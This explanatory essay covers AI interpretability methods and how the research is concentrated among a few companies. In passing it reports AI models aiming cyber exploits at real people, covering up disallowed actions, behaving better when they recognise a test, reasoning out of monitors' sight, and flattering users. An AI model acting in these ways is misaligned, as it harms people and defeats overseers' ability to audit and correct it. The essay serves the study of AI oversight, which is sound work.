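# The concentration of AI interpretability research and the case for public alternatives

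## Interpretability research and the access it needs

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Researchers today mainly study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers build these models by setting up a network of simple arithmetic units and adjusting the connections between them, over an enormous amount of text, until the network predicts text well. Nobody designed the procedure the resulting network follows, so researchers cannot simply look it up. Interpretability researchers try to recover that procedure, or at least useful parts of it.

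Interpretability researchers work with two sets of numbers, a model's weights and its activations. The weights are the strengths of the connections within the model. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, and anyone who has them can run and copy the model. The activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. A language model takes in text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. A neuron is one of the units that produce these numbers.

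David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told the writer Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while someone with an artificial network can look at billions of signals within minutes. The signals are hard to interpret. Bau summarizes the field as the study of what information the activations contain and what the model uses it for. Because activations may contain information that doesn't affect the answer, researchers also change them and watch what happens to the output.

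For years the most ambitious teams hoped to reverse-engineer whole models this way, but enthusiasm for that goal has declined. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it was turning towards practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards catching and explaining misbehaviour in current models.

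### Why a chat window is not enough

Bau's few minutes are enough only for someone with access to the numbers. Most people use a language model through a chat window or a programming interface, where they can only send inputs and see outputs. This is called black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, argues that any auditor should have at least this access, because queries are easy to repeat and work on any kind of system, and the answers show how the system really behaves.

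Testers can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that the choice of inputs influences the findings, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which helps testers, though it may not for long. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

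White-box access is permission to inspect a model's internals, and sometimes to change them. Casper and colleagues use the term for full access to the model's weights, activations and gradients (which measure how much the output would move if some internal number moved slightly), along with the right to train the model further. More limited access might show only the probability the model gave to each possible next token. Under what they call "de facto white-box" access, an outsider can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights. Controlled use of a model's internals without a copy of its weights is generally called structured access. According to Casper and colleagues, interpretability work on a model's mechanisms is feasible with de facto white-box access but impossible with queries and token probabilities alone.

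Even an auditor who has a model's weights has to ask separately for its training data, its documentation and the developer's own test results.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest white-box tool is the linear probe. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains it with an imaginary model of three neurons. A researcher runs texts about cats through the model, averages the activations and gets, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35). That list defines a direction, and the probe scores any new text by how far its activations point in that direction. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) score 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.70, which suggests the text is about cats. Activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) score 0.08. Real probes do this with thousands of neurons, and they need examples that someone has labelled as well as activations. If the cat examples were all about pet cats, the probe may miss texts about lions.

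A probe also detects only the concepts researchers choose to test for. The alternative is to examine neurons one by one, but for years that seemed hopeless because so many neurons responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons and each neuron takes part in many combinations.

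A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries, called latents, often match concepts people can recognise.

Researchers first run a large body of text through the model and save the activations at a chosen place, such as the output of the middle layer. Each token yields one list of activations, x, and a serious training run usually uses billions of tokens.

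The encoder then turns x into a much longer list, f(x), with one number for each latent. In lightly simplified notation from McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a set of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma 3 models, the formula is

f(x) = σ(E x + b)

where E is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a rule that turns every result below a threshold into zero and leaves the others alone. The Gemma dictionaries hold from about 16,000 to about a million latents, and the training aims for somewhere between 10 and 150 active ones per token.

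The decoder goes back the other way and builds an approximation of the original activations:

x̂ = D f(x) + c

Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, and c is another list of offsets. So x̂ is just the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength and added together. Training adjusts all these numbers, thresholds included, to make the following loss small:

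L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds a penalty of λ for each active latent. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) explains that the penalty is needed because the SAE could otherwise reproduce its input without separating anything. If the penalty is too high, though, the SAE loses information.

A toy example illustrates the trade-off. It has two neurons and three latents, with the directions (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for contracts and (0.6, 0.8) for bridges. The encoder scores each latent by multiplying its direction by the activations, number by number, and adding the results. The offsets are zero and the threshold is 1.8.

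A token has activations x = (1.12, 1.66). The scores are 1.12 for cats, 1.66 for contracts and 2.00 for bridges, so only bridges clears the threshold and f(x) = (0, 0, 2). Decoding gives 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which is off by 0.08 on one neuron and 0.06 on the other, a squared error of 0.01. With λ = 0.05, the loss is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. The cat and contract latents together could have reconstructed x perfectly, but with two active latents the loss would have been 0.10. With λ = 0.005, the pair would have the lower loss, at 0.010 against 0.015 for the bridge latent alone. The learned dictionary therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

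Earlier SAEs were trained with a penalty on the summed strength of the latents instead of their number. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs of this kind to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, though the SAE was trained only on text. The reconstruction may have missed as much as 35% of the variation in the activations, and about 65% of the latents in that dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

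To label a latent, researchers gather the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model writes a label based on them. Researchers can then check whether the label predicts which other passages activate the latent, and whether increasing the latent's activation changes the model's output as expected. The second check requires permission to alter activations as well as read them. Labels can still be unreliable after these checks. Astral Codex Ten describes a latent that seemed to mean "God" but actually activated on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no visible connection. McDougall and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed measure of how good an SAE is.

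### Tracing circuits

An SAE describes a model's state at one point, but not how one state produces the next. Researchers use transcoders to explain that step. A transcoder takes the input to a layer's main block of neurons and predicts the output, again using a few active latents.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a version whose latents can contribute to all later layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they trained up to 30 million latents, using about 16 billion tokens in the largest run. They replaced the neuron blocks with the latents and, for one prompt at a time, froze the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The effect of one latent on another is then a weighted sum, and the researchers can draw all these effects as a graph.

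In one example, the prompt names a fictional National Digital Analytics Group and opens a bracket with the letter N, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through latents that promote the word's initial letter, and the three paths meet at latents that promote "DAG".

The substitute network might reach the same answer as the original through different computations, so Ameisen and colleagues also changed activations in the original model to see whether the effects matched the graph. They mostly did. But on a small 18-layer model, their best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts before they corrected for its errors. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to particular tokens.

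Much of this apparatus may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly on the neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, without training a dictionary. One task was verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They set every neuron outside a candidate circuit to its average value and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result. Neuron circuits had previously looked roughly a hundred times larger because they were measured at a different point in the model.

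In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls the work solid but partly overstated, and points out that the new estimate is not directly comparable with an older one of 1.7%. But neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026).

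If the neuron results hold up, researchers can avoid the expense of training a dictionary, but outsiders will still need access to a model's activations to study its neurons.

Another recent method needs even more access. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in ordinary English and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes recognized it was being tested without saying so. The descriptions also contain invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and confirm their findings by other means.

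| Method | What researchers need from the model | What they must supply or train |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations, often from one layer | Labelled examples |
| SAE | Activations for, typically, billions of tokens | One dictionary for each place they study |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | Activations from every layer, gradients, and permission to change activations | Dictionaries that cover many layers |
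| Circuit tracing on neurons | Activations, gradients, and permission to change activations | No dictionary |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations, and the weights to make copies | Two further-trained copies of the model |

### Open models, closed models and public goods

Whether an outsider can use these methods depends first on the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Gemma, Llama or Qwen3-32B, and anyone with the hardware and skill can apply every method in the table to it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only as a service. Claude is closed, and Templeton and colleagues withheld even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet for reasons of safety and competition. Anthropic did release software for drawing circuit graphs, but its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) explains that the library works on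 popular open-weight models. Outside teams can therefore use the technique on those models, but they cannot rerun the Haiku study on Haiku.

Arguments over who should pay for this research often rely on the idea of a public good, which one person can use without depleting it and which nobody can easily keep from others. A published finding, such as that some 200 neurons handle verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, meets both conditions, because any number of people can use it and no one can withdraw it. The Gemma dictionaries come close, since Google released them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. An hour on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models, meets neither condition, because once one team has used the hour it is gone, and the owner can refuse it to everybody else. The weights of a closed model meet only the first condition, since any number of people could study them at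 once but the developer can keep them all out.

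## Who does the research and how concentrated it is

How concentrated interpretability research is depends on the measure. Many people study how models work, but only a few companies hold the weights of the leading closed models, and anyone else who wants to look inside those models depends entirely on these developers. In AI safety research as a whole, leading universities publish more papers than leading companies, but the companies' papers receive more of the citations. One interpretability start-up has raised far more money than a prominent public grant provides.

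### The main groups

Anthropic's interpretability team is probably the most prominent. It works on Claude, and part of its recent work has been investigating incidents. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that the team has put a lot of effort into finding out why. The answer often depends on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

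Google DeepMind has its own interpretability team, which includes Neel Nanda. OpenAI has worked on interpretability for years, with mixed results. Nick Cammarata, whose essay on neurons appeared above, was at OpenAI in 2023 and could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

In China, Alibaba's Qwen team builds open-weight models and studies them. In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud announced a collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The technical report, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), presents the SAEs as tools for improving models as well as explaining them. Like Google, Alibaba has given outsiders both open-weight models and SAEs already trained on them.

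Goodfire, where Cammarata now works, is a San Francisco start-up that sells interpretability tools. Its partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit, carried out the study of verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. David Bau runs one of the best-known university groups, at Northeastern, and also leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service for experiments on open models.

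Government institutes came to interpretability through testing AI models. Delaney, Guest and Williams's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says that the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) develops safety evaluations and runs them on leading companies' models. Testers can do much of that work without seeing a model's internals.

Many smaller groups also do interpretability research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda for the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. Of its 29 authors, nine gave a university as their affiliation, in cities as far apart as Boston, Tel Aviv and Melbourne. Three gave Anthropic (one of whom had done the work before joining), two gave Google DeepMind, one gave Goodfire and none gave OpenAI. Most of the others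 came from small research organisations such as EleutherAI, FAR AI and Timaeus, and six came from Apollo Research, which led the project. The authors aren't a representative sample of the field, but the list does show that there is expertise outside the companies.

### Counting papers

Delaney and colleagues made the most direct attempt to count what the companies publish. They collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if the company published it on its website, or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation. They found 80 papers and classed 19 (24%) as mechanistic interpretability. Only research on better human feedback for training had more papers, with 31.

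Most of the 19 papers came from Anthropic, though the exact number is unclear. Delaney and colleagues write in one passage that Anthropic produced 12 of "the 17 papers in this category", but everywhere else they count 19. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version, which omitted some papers because of faulty code. If the 12 is still right, Anthropic's share is 71% of 17 papers or 63% of 19.

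Even 63% is probably too high for Anthropic's share. In the comments under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind objected that the count missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. Conmy listed three missing papers, plus two blog posts that seemed comparable to the Anthropic updates the study had counted. Adding those five gives Anthropic 12 of 24 publications, or 50%. Adding two more papers that Conmy said would qualify under a looser definition gives it 12 of 26, or 46%.

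Oscar Delaney replied that the missing papers were overlooked because their titles lacked the search terms and Google DeepMind's website didn't link to them. Delaney had let each company decide what to call a paper, and Anthropic called its blog post updates papers. So Anthropic was clearly a leading producer among the three companies, but the size of its lead depends on the search terms and on what each company calls a paper.

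The count also leaves out everyone who doesn't work for those three companies, so we can't use it to work out their share of the field. In the same discussion, one commenter took the small number of papers as a sign that most safety research happens elsewhere. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thought counting papers was a bad method but agreed that the outside work looked competitive with the companies'. Both were discussing safety research in general, and neither gave a figure for interpretability.

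Academic databases don't solve the problem. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports a search of Web of Science, a large index of journals and conferences, for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". It returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, a worldwide total of 35 over three years. The database probably misses most of the research, so comparing the 19 papers above with this total would exaggerate the three companies' share, putting it at about half.

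Much interpretability research appears as preprints or on blogs. *Mechanist* (2026), a project to help AI systems search this literature, had to add research blogs that conventional databases don't index. Researchers also describe closely related mechanisms in different words, so keyword searches miss relevant papers even when they are indexed.

Publication counts can miss a lab's research, and Anthropic is the extreme case. Its interpretability team is one of the field's leading teams, but it publishes much of its work on its own website, Transformer Circuits. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research.

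### Counting citations

Strauss and colleagues got round this by collecting papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They compared five companies with six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, MIT, New York University, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The figures below cover all of these institutions' research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half of the paper and half of its citations.

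| Organisation | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| The six universities together | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about 21% of these papers and received about 48% of the citations.

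The pattern is similar for research on safety and reliability. Before any adjustment for shared authorship, the universities had 795 such papers and the companies 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any university in the group.

Interpretability is only one of the study's eight categories, so these figures do not measure interpretability alone. The companies lead in safety citations mainly because of their research on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing.

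The sample has other gaps. Northeastern isn't one of the six universities, so papers from Bau's group count only if they had co-authors at an institution in the sample. No university outside the United States is included. Strauss and colleagues counted research blog posts from Anthropic and OpenAI but didn't collect anything from Meta's website. They also note that the data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters. Because one paper can change a total that much, citation totals are a better measure of whose work gets noticed than of who does most of the research.

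Joint papers by companies and universities make credit harder to assign. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined such papers at two leading AI conferences and found that the first author usually came from a university. Counting by first author, as Delaney and colleagues partly did, would therefore credit most joint papers to universities, while counting any paper with a company author would credit them to companies. Strauss and colleagues divide the credit for each paper evenly among its authors, which seems fairest but assumes that they all contributed equally.

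None of these methods can count work that companies don't publish. Strauss and colleagues found that published research declined somewhat between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and suggest that competition may be part of the reason. This omission may matter less for interpretability than for other safety work. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas a paper on defending models against attack could help attackers.

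### People and where they move

Researchers are harder to count than papers because companies don't routinely publish the size of their interpretability teams. The best indication of the field's size may be attendance at its events. More than 600 people came to the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main AI conferences, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Some will have been curious visitors, and the figure doesn't show who employed them, but attendance that high suggests the field is much bigger than a few company teams.

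The pull towards industry is still strong. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, earn between $100,000 and $200,000. Most universities would struggle to match even the lower figure.

Researchers also move to get computing power. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reports on a US National Science Foundation workshop where academics described their working conditions. A university's shared cluster typically had a few hundred data-centre GPUs. Some academics could use company clusters with hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs through internships and joint projects. Many professors therefore spent a day a week or more in industry, or took long leaves of absence, and universities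 allowed this to avoid losing them altogether. In exchange for this access, the professors often couldn't publish the work they did there.

Delaney and colleagues expect interpretability research to do little for a company's reputation with customers, who mostly won't see it, but more for recruitment, because technical people can recognise impressive work. They also suggest that Anthropic's output may reflect its own history and values more than general commercial incentives. If so, the amount of interpretability research done by companies could change a good deal if Anthropic's priorities changed.

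People also move between companies. Tom McGrath founded DeepMind's interpretability team and then left to become Goodfire's chief scientist. Cammarata had already left OpenAI when he praised Goodfire in its first funding announcement in 2024 (*Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box of Generative AI*, carried by 01net). He later joined the company. Goodfire says its staff come from frontier labs and top research universities, and that some put academic careers on hold.

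These examples don't establish a rate, and researchers move in both directions. Strauss and colleagues describe experts as constantly moving from universities to company labs and back. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the centre of AI research has moved decisively to private laboratories, and that universities shouldn't try to compete at the technological frontier. That seems right for building the largest models, but less obviously so for interpretability, where a good group can do original work on a small open model. Delaney and colleagues even suggest that universities may be particularly well suited to interpretability research, because improving the techniques doesn't require the largest models and the results are publishable.

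### Money

Goodfire's funding is the easiest to follow because the company announces it. Goodfire raised $7 million in its first round in 2024. In April 2025 it raised $50 million in a round that Menlo Ventures led and Anthropic joined, according to *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the investment reflected a belief that mechanistic interpretability was among the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. The announcement doesn't say how much Anthropic invested.

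Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the investors. The list doesn't include Anthropic, but it ends with "and others", so Anthropic may still have invested. Goodfire's three rounds total $207 million.

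Public funding is much smaller than private funding. The National Science Foundation's grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric, one of the larger public awards for interpretability, was about $9 million. Goodfire's 2026 funding round alone was nearly 17 times as large.

The comparison somewhat overstates the gap between private and public research funding. Goodfire's investors expect a return, and their money also pays for engineers, a commercial platform and work with customers on subjects such as Alzheimer's disease. The grant pays for a service that other researchers can use. Public funders also support interpretability through ordinary grants to individual university groups, which are hard to add up. But even if the public total were several times $9 million, Goodfire alone would have raised more.

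The big developers' own spending on interpretability is missing from this picture because it comes out of budgets that cover much else. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. The share that went to interpretability is unknown, but even a small share of such large sums could exceed a university group's entire budget.

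### Who can study the strongest models

The field is highly concentrated when measured by access to proprietary models. Anthropic's team can examine a new Claude model before anyone outside the company has used it. In 2024, academics could buy GPT-4's outputs but had no access to the model itself, which Gil and Jha say limited the kinds of research they could do.

Open-weight models, including very large ones, are a partial substitute for closed ones. In February 2026, Goodfire published an account of collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI finds that the best open models trail the best closed ones by a fairly steady lag. An outside team with enough hardware can therefore study a model close to the frontier, though not the one most people use.

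The open models that outsiders study most, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, also come from companies. Meta, Google and Alibaba chose to release them, and companies change their minds. Epoch AI noted that by April 2026 Alibaba was showing signs of a shift towards closed releases. Meta had argued for openness in 2024, then reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed, and then said that it would eventually offer open versions. Baidu, by contrast, began to release weights after DeepSeek's success. Outsiders can keep using older models they have downloaded, but they depend on a handful of firms for open models close to the frontier.

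Cammarata's career illustrates the difference between having the expertise to study a model and having access to it. At Goodfire, he returned to GPT-2 XL, whose weights OpenAI had released long before, and used modern AI tools to help examine 500 randomly chosen neurons. He now estimates that about 70% of them have one main meaning. Nanda doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, since it may play a different role in combination with others. According to Hindustan Times, it's also too early to know whether the approach will work on the millions of neurons in a frontier model.

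Cammarata would need OpenAI's cooperation to find this out for its current models, and he may get it. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

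## The argument from single points of failure

Engineers call a part a single point of failure if its loss or error disables the whole system. A few interpretability teams could become such a part for AI safety. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Companies and governments will rely on interpretability when they decide whether a frontier model is safe.
2. Only a few groups can do that work on frontier models.
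3. Those groups can fail, one at a time or all together.
4. So safety decisions will depend on a fragile supply.

The claim about numbers is strongest for closed models, where often only the developer can see the activations. The claims about reliance and failure need more support.

### How much safety decisions rely on interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team describes its work as "a foundation for AI safety", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic commits to including interpretability findings in its assessments of Claude's behaviour. Drawing on 25 expert interviews, the UK's AI Security Institute argues more broadly in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) that safety increasingly depends on people's ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. Testers can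 do some of each using only model outputs, so this is only partly an argument for interpretability.

A better example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which Google DeepMind's team recounts in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition, and subtracting it while the model ran raised the rate to roughly 8%.

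Nobody could have made that correction through a chat window. Still, this is one case, and the audit also included a lot of ordinary testing. Without interpretability, Anthropic could have tried to write more realistic tests, although DeepMind's team thinks that will be very difficult in the long run. The premise seems about half true today, and it will become more true if models keep getting better at spotting tests and at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

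### When a company closes or redirects a team

The best-known closure is that of OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team.

OpenAI's interpretability group trained one of the largest sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of the time. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. To see how much the SAE missed, the group replaced GPT-4's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

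OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team by the time the paper appeared in June 2024. Sutskever and Leike had resigned in the same week in May, and OpenAI had reassigned the remaining staff of about 25.

The team had been short of resources for some time. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, cites about six anonymous sources who said that the team never got close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra GPUs. One source said nobody had ever specified what the 20% meant. It could have been 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. Most sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned as chief executive within days, but one said it had been there from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions,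 but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was also the only member with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue successfully for the team's share. If that's right, the team itself had a single point of failure.

OpenAI gave a different account of the closure, saying it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams, and all the companies argued that this was better than keeping safety work separate. Critics replied that a dedicated team is more likely to get resources and a say in decisions.

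Later events in interpretability partly support OpenAI. The company still has an interpretability team, which Dan Mossing leads, according to his profile from MATS, a research training programme. Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 paper, stayed in the field and tried a different approach. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (November 2025), described training models in which most of the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections for a researcher to follow.

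A month later, Tom Dupré la Tour, another main contributor to the GPT-4 paper, was still using SAEs at OpenAI. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a model that had begun to misbehave in other ways after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated which latents had contributed most to the bad ones. Then they strengthened or weakened those latents and checked whether the behaviour changed. The top-ranked latent was associated with provocative, exaggerated language, and it also ranked first in a separate study of a model that too readily endorsed users' beliefs.

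So OpenAI kept some of the people and the method. It's much harder to say what was lost. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but that problem began before the closure.

OpenAI has continued to reorganize its safety work. In early 2026 it disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team and moved the staff elsewhere, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In July, as its head of safety systems was leaving, it put its safety teams under a research executive for the second time in less than two years, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

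The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams handle biological and cyber risks. None of these were interpretability teams, so the episodes mainly show how quickly a company can reorganise safety work without asking anyone outside.

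A team can also change direction because its own researchers think it should. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both turned towards practical problems for this reason, and they may well be right. But DeepMind's researchers concede that they can't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would succeed with time and investment. If reverse-engineering turns out to be necessary, two of the best-equipped teams will have cut back on it at around the same time.

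### When groups share a mistaken method

The field's reliance on SAEs comes closest to testing this worry. Anthropic and OpenAI both trained very large SAEs in 2024. In a progress update from the same period, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. If SAEs have a systematic blind spot, every group that relies on them is likely to share it.

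In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check an SAE's dictionary against, so the researchers tested SAEs on a practical task. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day be useful for ambitious tasks, they should already be useful for something.

The researchers used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained detectors on 4,046 examples to identify prompts that ask for something harmful. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 examples of a different kind. Some were harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals, and these jailbreaks didn't appear in the training examples. Others only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

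The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage here. A detector built from a few meaningful latents should have less chance to latch on to accidental features of the training examples. It didn't work out that way:

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations | Nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar examples |
| One SAE latent | Failed to fit even the training examples |
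| About 20 SAE latents | Worked on familiar examples, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| SAE latents after extra training on chat data | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Significantly worse than on the original activations, for unfamiliar examples |

The last row suggests that the SAE lost information about harmful intent. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find, and the probe may succeed by combining many concepts. Smith and colleagues leave that open. Either way, someone who looked only at the latents would have had a worse detector than someone who used a probe, the simplest tool in the field.

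SAEs did help in one way, by exposing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as brackets at the end, which the researchers then removed. This probably made the linear probes look a little better too. But the team thought it could have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. SAEs initially looked promising for spotting bad data, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to win, admit that good early results repeatedly misled them and that the improvements disappeared whenever they worked hard to find a strong alternative.

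These two sets of negative results aren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But Smith and colleagues cite other groups that found SAEs disappointing for steering models and making them forget things.

Google DeepMind's team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had put too much effort into it, though it said that SAEs aren't useless and that others should still work on them. The team later wrote that it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks instead of mostly trying to improve the reconstructions. SAEs didn't beat simpler steering on Sonnet 4.5 either, where the best method used a direction taken from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

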